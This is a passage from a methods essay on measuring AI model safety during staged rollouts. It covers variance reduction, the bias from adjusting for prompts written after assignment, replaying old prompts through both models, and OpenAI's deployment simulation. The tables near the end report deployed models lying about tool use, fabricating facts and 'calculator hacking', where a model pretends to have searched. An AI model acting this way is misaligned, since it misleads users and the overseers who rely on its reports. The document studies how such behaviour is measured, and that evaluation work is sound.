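| Organ donation survey | 4% | 2.1% | 4% |
| Marketing email | 2.9% | 1.1% | not reported |
| Search ranking, 5,000 users | 15.5% | 1.3% | 16.4% |

The figures are variance reductions. The conventional data were ten psychological and demographic measures in the surveys, eight facts about each customer in the email test, and the user's past conversions in the search trial. The AI prediction never reduced variance more than the conventional data did, and in the search trial it removed only about 1% of the variance that remained after adjusting for past conversions. The estimated effect of the new ranking was still inconclusive.

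In the surveys, subtracting the raw predictions raised the variance by 8% for green energy, where the correlation was 0.37, and by 36% for organ donation, where it was 0.13. These increases are smaller than expected from the table of correlations, apparently because the AI's answers varied less than people's.

Arbour and colleagues also tried using the AI's answer as the outcome each person would have had in the other arm. This gave the wrong sign in both surveys. In the green energy survey, the ordinary estimate was that the default raised uptake by 25 percentage points, while the AI-assisted estimate was a fall of 20 points, with a slightly smaller standard error. A developer that filled in missing outcomes this way could mistake a harmful model for a safer one.

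None of these experiments measures an AI model's misbehaviour. The search trial is the closest match to a rollout because it has a sparse outcome and a record of each user's past behaviour. The AI prediction added very little in that trial.

Text may help more when no earlier measurement of the outcome exists. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalysed a trial that made some scientific papers free to read and counted their citations three years later. The original analysis had only four covariates. The reanalysis used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, to score each paper's abstract for likely citations and ten other qualities. For papers in *Science*, adding these scores reduced the variance of the estimated effect by about a third, as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. In a trial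 of an algebra course, where a strong pretest was already available, the same approach improved precision only as much as adding 3% more students would have.

By the same logic, reading users' conversations would be most useful for a kind of misbehaviour that the old model never showed. Every user's past count is then zero, so CUPED cannot use it to reduce variance, but the conversations may still show which users are likely to encounter the misbehaviour.

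### Turning conversations into covariates

The developer can use conversations as covariates by converting them to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The developer could average the embeddings of everything a user wrote in the month before the split. But a typical embedding may have a thousand numbers, and estimating a thousand slopes from 10,000 treated users would add roughly 10% to the remaining variance. It is usually better to use data from earlier months to train a predictor that turns the embedding into a single risk score.

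A language model can also estimate the risk directly by reading the conversations or a summary of them. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (Engh and Aronow, 2025) found that a language model's guesses improved on embeddings alone in a small dataset of online jewellery auctions.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety notes that might serve as inputs to a risk score. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not mention using them to analyse experiments. It says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, so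 using them as covariates would probably require a new policy.

The score should be continuous. In the harassment example, even the riskiest 1% of turns go wrong only 2.5% of the time, so a model limited to yes or no should predict no every time. Those identical predictions would be useless as a covariate, but a probability can still distinguish a 2.5% risk from a 0.025% one. Lowe and colleagues had this problem when they asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of 1,003 defendants in a study of reoffending would be arrested again, and it predicted no for all of them.

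There are several ways to get a continuous score:

- **Token probabilities.** The developer reads off the probability that the model gave to "yes" before it chose an answer. In the green energy survey, this raised the variance reduction from 13.0% to 13.7%.
- **Repeated answers.** Arbour and colleagues suggest averaging 10 to 20 randomly sampled answers. This is too coarse for rare events, because even one "yes" in 20 would mean a 5% risk.
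- **A direct estimate.** The developer asks for a number from 0 to 100. This was the only method that worked in the email test, where the others gave most customers a probability near zero.
- **Comparisons.** Lowe and colleagues showed the model two people at a time, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each one. This gave the defendants different scores, though the scores did not improve precision because reoffending was hard to predict from any of the data.

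No method was best in every case, so the developer should test the methods on data from past months. Arbour and colleagues warn that trying one prompt after another on the experiment's own data is a new form of choosing the analysis after seeing the results, so the developer should finalize the prompt and the predicting model before the rollout.

A language model that has not been fitted to the experiment's outcomes needs no cross-fitting, but its training data may still have included information about them. Lowe and colleagues worried that GPT-4o-mini had learned during training which papers became famous, although their checks found no sign of it. A developer would have the same problem if it used a model trained on conversations from the rollout.

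### A possible design: replaying old prompts through both models

A developer could also measure users' risk by running their old prompts through the two models. No developer appears to have reported doing this to adjust an experiment, so the design below is an inference from the methods above.

The developer would take prompts that each user wrote before the split, along with the preceding conversation, and have both the old and the new model reply. A grader would score the replies for risk. Each user's average score under the old model and average score under the new one would both go into Lin's regression as covariates. Every user in the analysis needs both scores, whichever model they were assigned.

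The new model's score could be especially useful at a 1% stage, when the gain from adjustment depends almost entirely on how well the covariates predict outcomes under the new model. If the new model fails with different users than the old one did, those users' past records will predict little, but the replayed replies might show which users they are.

Some companies already compare what two systems would do with the same request. In 25 experiments on search ranking at Airbnb, Deng and colleagues identified the part of each booking that both rankers would have produced almost equally, and removed it as noise. This raised the number of statistically significant results from four to eight. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that giving less weight to actions that both systems might have taken never increases the variance. This weighting would help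 little with chatbots, because two models rarely write the same long reply. Both methods also use requests made during the experiment, whereas replay would use only older prompts.

The main drawback of replay is that it requires generating and grading so many replies. Replaying ten prompts for each of 10,000 treated users and 50,000 randomly chosen control users, once through each model, produces 1.2 million replies. At 50 bad replies per 100,000, only about 600 would be bad, so at least 99% of users would score zero on a yes-or-no label. The grader would have to give a continuous score for the covariates to be of much use.

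Replaying each prompt many times would give better scores, but adding users may improve precision with less work. In the earlier example, with 10,000 users in each arm and 100 turns per user in each period, past counts removed 25% of the variance and six periods of history removed 43%. If the two models' risks are proportional, five extra replies to every old prompt would at best be as informative as five more periods, and would require generating 10 million replies. The developer could get the same precision by adding 31% more users and grading their past and current turns, which would take about 1.25 million grades. Replay makes more sense when adding users would expose more people to a model the developer does not yet trust.

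Nobody knows how large the gain would be. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between the misbehaviour rates they forecast by replay and the rates they later observed, but this compares whole categories of behaviour across model releases. Their data could not show whether replay predicts which users will get a bad reply, because OpenAI had removed the account identifiers to protect privacy. The design would need to link the scores back to accounts, and it would have no scores for new users or for users who do not allow this use of their conversations.

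A developer could run a small pilot on an earlier rollout, replaying prompts from before that rollout through both models. The developer would then check how much adding the two scores to the past counts improves predictions of each user's graded outcomes.

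## Which user and prompt information remains a valid covariate

The replay design uses only prompts that people wrote before the split, because a covariate is valid only if the assigned model cannot have influenced its value. Prompts from the rollout would usually predict the replies better, but the assigned model could have influenced them. Zhang and colleagues state the validity condition as an assumption before defining any version of CUPED, and the proof that adjustment causes no bias depends on it.

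A covariate is valid if the assigned model could not have influenced it, even if it reflects an event during the rollout. If a hurricane hits part of the country in the second week, whether a user lives in its path is a valid covariate, as long as the developer uses the address from before the split. A covariate about the period before the rollout can be invalid if it is computed later. Suppose the developer computes each user's history at the end of the rollout, and some people have deleted their old conversations after an alarming reply from the new model. The history that survives then depends on the assigned model. To prevent this, the developer should compute covariates based on history before the split and store the resulting numbers.

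### From account history to conversation length

Account history recorded before assignment remains a valid covariate however much the new model changes users' behaviour. A programmer who used the old model only for code may start telling the new one about her divorce, but that doesn't alter her record from the month before assignment, and the expected difference in account history between the arms is still zero. The new model can change only the slope relating that history to the outcome. If it gives users new habits, their history predicts their behaviour less well, and adjustment removes less noise.

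The first prompt after assignment is also valid, provided the user wrote it before seeing any output from the new model or any sign of having it. It can even be the tenth message of a conversation that began under the old model, because the old model wrote the nine earlier replies in both arms. Signs of the assignment are easy to overlook. A new name in the model menu or suggested questions written by the new model can change what people type, and a banner announcing the new model may change who sends a prompt at all. Users in both arms should therefore see the same screen.

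Many chat products let people edit a message and ask again, so the log must keep the original wording of the first prompt, not the version the user wrote after a bad reply. If a classifier labels the prompt, its input should include only the prompt and whatever came before it, because labels based partly on the reply would depend on the model even though the prompt does not.

From the second prompt onwards, the assigned model may have influenced what the user writes. For example, a refusal often makes people rephrase, and a warm reply may lead them to confess something. These later prompts are post-treatment variables, so they are not valid covariates.

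The first prompt of a later conversation also fails the rule, because the user remembers the earlier conversations. Someone who found the new model comforting on Monday may bring it a harder problem on Thursday, and someone who caught it inventing a citation may stop asking it about research. If the product stores memories between conversations, the earlier replies can also affect the new conversation directly. The change in what people write may still turn out to be small when measured.

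Conversation length is not a valid covariate, because the model affects it at every turn. A model that encourages emotional reliance will probably keep people talking, so adjusting for length would remove some of the harm the developer wants to measure. Comparing only the conversations that reach a tenth turn is also a mistake, because the users who get that far with one model may differ from those who get that far with the other. Coppock (2019) discusses the same problem in an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names, then compared how friendly the responses were. The Latino names got a response 64.8% of the time and the others 70.5%, so the officials who answered one group may have differed from those who answered the other. The user's average conversation length before the split is a valid substitute.

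### The size of the error

Suppose the new model shifts the covariate by an average of δ, so that $E[D_X]=\delta$ instead of zero. The earlier derivation then gives

$$E[\hat\tau_{\text{adj}}]=E[D_Y]-\theta E[D_X]=\tau-\theta\delta$$

Here τ is the total effect of the new model on the outcome, including changes that come through users' behaviour. The adjusted estimate is biased by −θδ. Giving each arm its own slope does not remove this bias, because it is equivalent to using one common slope, which multiplies the same gap. More data does not remove it either. As the rollout grows, the standard error shrinks but θδ stays the same, so the developer becomes increasingly confident in a wrong estimate.

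If the new model leads people to write riskier prompts, and riskier prompts lead to more bad replies, θ and δ are both positive, and the adjustment hides part of the harm and can hide all of it. In the following example, both models fail on 1% of prompts from people in distress and on 0.01% of other prompts, but the new model receives more prompts from people in distress.

| | Old model | New model |
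|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that express distress | 2% | 3% |
| Failures per 100,000 distress prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures per 100,000 other prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Failures per 100,000 turns overall | 29.8 | 39.7 |

The overall failure rate rises by a third, which means 99,000 more failures a week in a product that handles a billion turns a week. But if the developer adjusts for prompt type, the estimated rise is zero. The adjustment subtracts the slope, which is the 0.99-percentage-point difference between the two prompt types' failure rates, multiplied by the one-percentage-point shift in the prompt mix. This equals 9.9 per 100,000, which is the entire rise.

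The developer would probably have detected the harm from the unadjusted comparison. With a million turns in each arm, the expected number of failures is 298 under the old model and 397 under the new one, a difference of 3.8 standard errors if turns are independent. The adjustment also adds almost no precision, because prompt type explains only about 0.7% of the variance in failures.

### Equal prompts, different users

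The adjusted figure in that example does at least answer a narrower question correctly. It gives the fixed-prompt effect, which is the change in the model's replies when the prompts and preceding conversation are held the same. That effect really is zero. In many rollouts, though, the adjusted figure will not be the fixed-prompt effect either, because of traits that nobody has measured, such as a user's vulnerability:

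$$\text{assigned model}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{prompt}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{vulnerability}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{bad reply}$$

A user's prompt is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, because both the model and the user's vulnerability affect what the user writes. Random assignment makes the model and vulnerability unrelated across all users, but they become related among users who write the same kind of prompt. Suppose the new model is so warm that many people start telling it their troubles. A distress prompt is then much weaker evidence of vulnerability in the treatment arm than in the control arm, where few people bring up their troubles. An analyst who compares the distress prompts in the two arms is therefore comparing groups of users who differ in vulnerability.

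To isolate this error, suppose one user in ten is vulnerable. In any week, 5% of vulnerable users and 0.5% of the others get a bad reply, regardless of which model they have or what type of prompt they write.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who write a distress prompt | 40% | 60% |
| Other users who write one | 2% | 10% |
| Vulnerable share of those who write one | 69% | 40% |
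| Bad replies among those who write one | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Bad replies among those who do not | 0.79% | 0.71% |
| Bad replies among all users | 0.95% | 0.95% |

The two models are equally safe, but the new one looks safer in both groups of users. With arms of equal size, ordinary regression adjustment would give an estimate that the new model lowers the rate of bad replies by about 0.18 percentage points, almost a fifth. This error is again −θδ, with a slope θ of about 0.02 and a shift δ of 9.2 percentage points. The adjusted estimate of the total effect is always wrong by exactly −θδ, whatever the cause. Here, the unmeasured trait also makes it wrong as an estimate of the fixed-prompt effect.

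Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, work out this second error for a simple linear model. Let *u* be the unmeasured trait, κ its effect on the outcome, *T* the treatment and *x* the post-treatment variable. Among people with the same *x*, the expected difference between the arms is

$$\text{direct effect}+\kappa\,\big(E[u\mid T=1,x]-E[u\mid T=0,x]\big)$$

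Nobody has measured *u*, so the second term can have any size and either sign. Controlling for *x* in a regression produces a weighted average of these errors across values of *x*, and they rarely cancel.

Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a justice on Colorado's supreme court, and half also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The participants leaned Democratic, and learning of Trump's choice reduced support for keeping her on the Colorado court by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After the biography, the researchers also asked participants how far Eid's ideology was from their own. When they adjusted for the answers, the estimated effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant.

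Splitting the sample by perceived distance was worse. The Trump connection appeared to raise Eid's support by 0.26 points among participants who felt close to her and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Reading about Trump made people think Eid was more conservative, so those who still felt close to her were themselves more conservative than their counterparts in the control group. A developer who reports results separately for distress prompts and other prompts could produce the same kind of reversal.

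Researchers often make the mistake of controlling for a post-treatment variable or using one to select data. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals did this. In nine of the 35, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, allowed adjustment for a variable measured after treatment begins in two cases, both limited to studies without random assignment. In the first, the variable substitutes for something important that nobody measured beforehand, as when a test score from the second year of high school replaces a missing score from before high school. In the second, the groups differ greatly in something the treatment should hardly affect. In both cases, he thought researchers would usually need to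 check how their conclusions change under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable.

Neither exception is much use in a randomised rollout, because the arms differ beforehand only by chance. Doing without a covariate therefore reduces precision but does not introduce bias. A large, unexplained difference between the arms in something the model could not plausibly affect, such as the share of users in Brazil, suggests a fault in the assignment, and the developer should find that fault rather than adjust for the difference.

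### When analysts want the fixed-prompt effect

A regression on live prompts estimates the effect at fixed prompts only under extra assumptions. Some analysts reasonably want that effect, because an engineer trying to repair a model needs to know whether it handles the same requests worse than before, regardless of who chose to confide in it.

The main assumption, sequential ignorability, implies that among users with the same recorded covariates and the same model, no unmeasured trait affects both the prompt and the outcome. Montgomery and colleagues point out that many methods for separating a treatment's direct and indirect effects rely on this assumption. Randomising the model does not make it true, because users still choose their own prompts.

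Chatbot experiments come closer to satisfying this condition than most others, at least when the outcome is a label on the reply. The user affects the model's reply only through what the model receives. If two people send the same text with the same preceding conversation, stored memories and settings, the model is equally likely to give either of them a bad reply, however vulnerable one of them is. An analyst who could hold the entire input fixed would not need to measure vulnerability. But long inputs hardly ever occur word for word in both arms, so the regression has to use a summary, such as a topic label or an embedding, and vulnerable people may write differently in ways the summary leaves out. If the outcome is something the user does, such as coming back the next day, vulnerability can affect it even when the text is identical.

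In a conversation, earlier replies influence both the next prompt and the next reply, so an analyst who holds only the prompt fixed leaves out a common cause. Holding the earlier conversation fixed as well gives the effect on the next reply alone, which excludes any damage the new model did in earlier turns. Both arms also need enough prompts of each kind, because the developer can't compare the two models on a kind of prompt that only users of the new model write.

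Montgomery and colleagues mention experiments in which the researcher directly controls the intermediate variable. Replaying recorded prompts through both models does this, so it needs no assumption about why users wrote what they did. But a decision about the rollout still needs the total effect, even if the fixed-prompt effect is estimated perfectly. In the distress example, the fixed-prompt effect is zero, but a third more failures reach users.

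### Data gathered during the experiment

Some researchers think excluding everything recorded after assignment is too strict. Zhexiao Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, studied experiments at the online marketplace Etsy. They argue that a small interface change, such as a redesigned button, may affect how many people buy something without affecting how many product pages they view. Page views during the experiment would then be safe to use as a covariate, and they predict purchases better than last month's page views do.

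Lin and Crespo require only that the covariate's true average be the same in both arms. This is enough for a linear adjustment, even if the treatment raises the covariate for some users and lowers it for others, because the bias, −θδ, depends only on the average shift. A flexible predictor such as boosted trees could respond to any difference in the covariate's distribution, so it generally needs the whole distribution to be the same in both arms.

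They tried the method on 29 experiments run over one month. The first step adjusted for a prediction based on 117 facts recorded beforehand, and the second for 23 counts recorded during the experiments. The second step removed a comparable or larger share of the variance that the first had left. To choose the 23 counts, they tested each candidate for differences between the arms and combined the results across all 29 experiments. They also advise using knowledge of the product to exclude any variable through which the treatment is likely to act. When in doubt, they prefer to exclude a covariate, because wrongly including one can cause bias, while wrongly excluding one only reduces precision.

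The argument is plausible when the change is to a button. A new chatbot model changes what people are responding to in every message, so it is hard to name a feature of their later prompts that it would not affect. The best candidate might be use of a separate tool that the rollout does not touch, such as an image generator. Even that use could fall if the new model explains things well enough that people need fewer pictures.

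Deng and colleagues accept a small bias in exchange for a large reduction in noise. In the 25 Airbnb ranking experiments described earlier, the new ranking could have affected the part of each booking that they removed, so they used the experiments to estimate how much the true effects on that part varied. The noise in that part had about five times the variance of the noise in the rest of the metric, but the true effects on it had less than a seventh of the variance of the true effects on the rest. By these estimates, removing it reduces the expected squared error by about 73%, even after counting the bias.

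However, removing the noisy part of the metric would bias the estimate, overstating a ranking's effect by about 10% on average, because the true effects on the two parts tended to have opposite signs. Deng and colleagues derive the fraction of the noisy part that an analyst should keep to minimise the expected squared error. With these estimates, that fraction is about 9%.

This method relies on a record of many similar experiments and on the next one resembling them. Airbnb's 25 experiments all changed the same kind of system. A chatbot developer releases far fewer models, and each may differ from the last in ways that affect what people write. An average over past rollouts would also reveal little about the current model if it were an exception, and a safety comparison is meant to find exceptions.

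### Why a balance test cannot rescue a doubtful covariate

A covariate is not necessarily valid to adjust for just because its average does not differ significantly between the two arms. Lin and Crespo use such tests for screening, but they describe a passed test as "a diagnostic rather than a proof", and even that overstates what a passed test shows in a single rollout.

With the best slope, adjustment lowers the variance of the estimate by $\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D_X)$. If the model has shifted the covariate by δ, adjustment also adds a squared bias of $\theta^2\delta^2$. It therefore reduces the expected squared error only if

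$$|\delta|<\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D_X)}$$

The shift must be smaller than one standard error of the covariate gap, and a test on the same users cannot reliably detect a shift that small. The table uses the numbers from the flattery example (50,000 users per arm and a correlation of 0.6) but assumes that the developer measured the covariate during the rollout.

| True shift in the covariate | In standard errors | Chance that a 5% test detects it | Bias in the estimate | Expected squared error compared with no adjustment |
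|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0 | −36% |
| 0.06 points | 0.5 | 8% | −0.04 | −27% |
| 0.13 points | 1 | 17% | −0.08 | no change |
| 0.25 points | 2 | 52% | −0.15 | +108% |
| 0.38 points | 3 | 85% | −0.23 | +288% |

When the shift is two standard errors, the test misses it almost half the time, and adjusting doubles the expected squared error. For a given true shift δ, the adjusted estimate is off by −θδ on average whether or not the rollout passes the test. This is because θ is chosen to make $D_Y-\theta D_X$ uncorrelated with $D_X$, which makes the two independent in large samples.

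The analyst might try to estimate the shift and add the missing θδ back. But the estimate of δ from these users is $D_X$ itself, and adding it back gives

$$(D_Y-\theta D_X)+\theta D_X=D_Y$$

Adjustment gains precision by treating the whole covariate gap between the groups as chance. If the model may have caused some of the gap, data from the same users cannot show how much, because an estimate of δ, the model's effect on the covariate, contains the same noise that the adjustment was meant to remove. Correcting the adjusted result with that estimate gives back the unadjusted difference in means.

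Lin and Crespo also suggest equivalence tests, which reverse the burden of proof. The analyst sets a bound and uses the covariate only if the data show that the shift is smaller. At the usual 5% level, the data can never establish a bound tighter than about 1.64 standard errors, even if the observed gap is zero. Adjustment is worthwhile only if the shift is below one standard error, which an equivalence test on the same users cannot show.

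Data from other experiments can tighten the bound. If 29 experiments of equal size all had the same shift, averaging them would make the standard error about five times smaller. But the average would measure how earlier treatments shifted the covariate, and the developer would still have to argue that the new model does the same.

Even if the new model did not change the average share of distress prompts, a comparison restricted to those prompts could be biased. If the model led some people to write more distress prompts and others to write fewer, the share could be the same under both models while different kinds of people wrote them. A linear adjustment would still estimate the total effect correctly.

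### Contaminated, missing and shared histories

Even account history can break the rule when a rollout has several stages. Suppose a developer expands a new model from 5% of users to 50% and uses the month before the expansion as the covariate period. A tenth of the treatment arm already had the new model during that month. If the model changes scores by the same amount in both periods, the covariate difference between arms includes a tenth of the effect, and adjustment with a slope of 0.6 removes 6% of the effect. If the expansion were from 25% to 50%, the adjustment would remove 30%. If the arms stay the same and the developer uses the first stage as history for the second, the adjustment removes 60%.

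The simplest remedy is to end the covariate period before the first stage, although older records are usually less predictive. Alternatively, the developer can compare only the newly added users with the control arm, because both groups had the old model throughout the previous month and users were assigned to them at random.

Earlier rollouts can cause the same problem. If a developer always assigns accounts by the same pseudo-random number, the same people get every new model first, and their histories differ from everyone else's before the current rollout begins. A fresh random assignment for each rollout makes the expected gap zero again. Some users' histories will still reflect an earlier model, but those users are equally likely to be in either arm. This also applies when a developer withdraws a model, repairs it and releases it again.

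New users have no history from before assignment. Because this is known before assignment, the developer can give them the average past score and add a second covariate that marks them as new. If 30% of users are new and their outcomes vary as much as everyone else's, a covariate that would remove 36% of the variance if every user had a history removes about 25%. Dropping new users would restore the full 36%, but the result would no longer cover them, and they may use the product quite differently.

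Lin and Crespo give new users as one reason for using data from during the experiment. The first prompt and sign-up details, such as country or device, safely provide some of that information. A developer could also ask new users a few questions before assigning them a model, but the questions may change how people behave. For example, someone who has just answered a question about loneliness may be more likely to talk to the chatbot about it. Both arms would get the question, so the comparison would still be fair, but it would estimate the new model's effect on people who had been asked. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between asking such questions before and after treatment.

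The history of a shared account can still be a useful covariate. If a couple share an account and both keep using it as before, their combined history can predict their combined outcome as well as one person's history predicts that person's outcome. The correlation falls only if the mix of people using the account changes. The first prompt is a valid covariate only if it is the first from the account as a whole. Once one partner has used the new model, the other may see that conversation in the account's list of chats, which could affect what they write.

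If a user has two accounts, with the new model at work and the old one at home, what she learns at work may change what she asks at home. Her home account's first prompt after assignment is then no longer a valid covariate. That account's outcomes then also partly reflect the new model, and no adjustment can correct this. A developer that can tell which accounts belong to the same person can assign them all the same model.

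## How much users change their prompts, and what replaying old prompts shows

A developer should not adjust for the prompts people write during a rollout, but it helps to know how much the new model changes them. If the change is small, the total effect is close to the fixed-prompt effect, and tests on old conversations should predict the rollout fairly well. If the change is large, a model can pass those tests and still do more harm once people use it.

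Replay can help measure the shift, because it shows what would have happened if the model had changed and the prompts had not.

### Two experiments with image generators

The clearest measurement so far comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 3,750 participants wrote almost 37,000 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which one they had.

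In one experiment, participants tried to copy a target image as closely as possible. In the other, they designed a logo from a short brief. Everyone wrote at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers used an image-recognition model to score how similar the copies were to the target. For the logos, they used a language model to compare pairs of designs and turned the results into a quality score.

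People with DALL-E 3 got better results than people with DALL-E 2 in both tasks. They also wrote longer prompts, by 24% in the copying task and 24.7% in the logo task, and kept more of their previous prompt each time. In the copying task, the gap in length widened with each attempt. The share of nouns and adjectives was about the same in both groups, so the extra words probably added description. Since participants didn't know which model they had, they must have been responding to the images it produced.

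Jahani and colleagues then replayed each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the average scores relative to the score of DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Model that drew the images | Copying task | Logo task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 | −0.013 |
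| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.808 |

In the copying task, running the old prompts on the new model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Replacing the old prompts with those written for DALL-E 3 added 0.0079, or 48%. The researchers estimated the three effects separately, so they do not add up exactly. In the logo task, the model accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompts for 7.2%, but the prompt effect was not statistically significant.

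The prompts grew by the same amount in both tasks but mattered much more in one. So a developer who finds that users of a new chatbot write 24% more has to replay the prompts to learn whether the prompt shift has changed the rate of bad replies.

The figure of one half for the copying task is also quite uncertain. The p-value for the prompt part, 0.024, implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, or between 6% and 90% of the total gain. The split depends on the order of the two changes too. If we change the prompts first and keep DALL-E 2, the prompts add only 0.0020, and switching models accounts for the remaining 88% of the gain. Jahani and colleagues say this is because DALL-E 2 could not use the extra detail. That seems plausible, but each prompt effect has a standard error of about 0.0035, so some of the difference between them may be chance.

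### How a chatbot's style changes what people write

The model in the image experiments did not remember earlier prompts, and participants knew this. A chatbot has more ways to influence its users, because it can ask questions, express sympathy and refer to earlier conversations. In several recent experiments, researchers have randomly varied a chatbot's behaviour and measured what people did next.

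In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a control group's received no information about them. The researchers counted how often people disclosed something personal in their messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and about 0.25 in the group whose chatbot received summaries. Averaged over the study, the summary group disclosed about 10% more than the control group, a difference just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

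The groups did not differ in how much participants said they had disclosed, so a developer that relied on a survey of its users would have missed a change visible in their messages. But the message analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

Other studies disagree widely about the size of such effects:

- Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, gave people either a friendly or a direct chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map. The chatbot's tone made no significant difference to how many messages they sent or how long these were.
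- *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a persuasive chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average.
- *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) compared three chatbots designed to help couples talk, with 24 participants or couples in each group. The average number of words written was 240 with a basic prompt, 508 with a chatbot that offered support itself, and 1,077 with one that helped partners support each other.

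Someone asking for directions has little reason to write differently to a friendly chatbot, but a couple discussing their relationship can say much more if the chatbot encourages it. The couples' chatbots also differed from one another far more than successive versions of a commercial model usually would. None of these studies compared an old model with its replacement, so they show that a prompt shift can happen but not how large it would be in a typical rollout. They suggest looking first at emotional and personal conversations, where the shift may be largest and some of the harms are serious.

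### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay on a chatbot is the work by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who used it to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the conversation opening.
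2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, add any to the list of behaviours to track, and fix the grading instructions.
4. Grade the replies, and use the rate of each misbehaviour as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments.

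Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three successive releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of especially difficult prompts, was right in seven. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. For the other four, which concerned GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

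Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours: 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

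| Behaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying old prompts predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

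### What the forecast errors say about prompt shift

A forecast can be wrong because people wrote different prompts to the new model, or because replay does not reproduce the live product faithfully. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. If replay were perfect, this would reproduce GPT-5.4's live rates, apart from sampling noise. Any larger difference is due to the replay environment, such as different settings or unrealistic tools. The difference between GPT-5.4's replies to its own openings and its replies to GPT-5.2's openings must then be due to the openings:

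$$\frac{\text{live rate}}{\text{forecast}}=\frac{\text{live rate}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4 openings}}\times\frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4 openings}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.2 openings}}$$

The live rate and the forecast both refer to GPT-5.4, and it wrote the replies in both replays.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. The openings can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking miss, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low, as we would expect if people had opened up more to the new model, but the environment must have contributed to that error too, because it is larger than 2.5.

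Some of the factor of 2.5 may be due to chance. If a behaviour occurs twice in every 100,000 replies, a replay of 200,000 openings will produce about four cases. Two such replays of identical traffic would differ by a factor of 2.5 or more about a fifth of the time. The factor of 2.5 is also the largest from 20 comparisons.

Prompt shift still matters, because a developer running a rollout may want to detect a change much smaller than a factor of 2.5. Harassment, for example, rose only 13% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and a prompt shift could produce or hide a change of that size without being noticeable among these errors.

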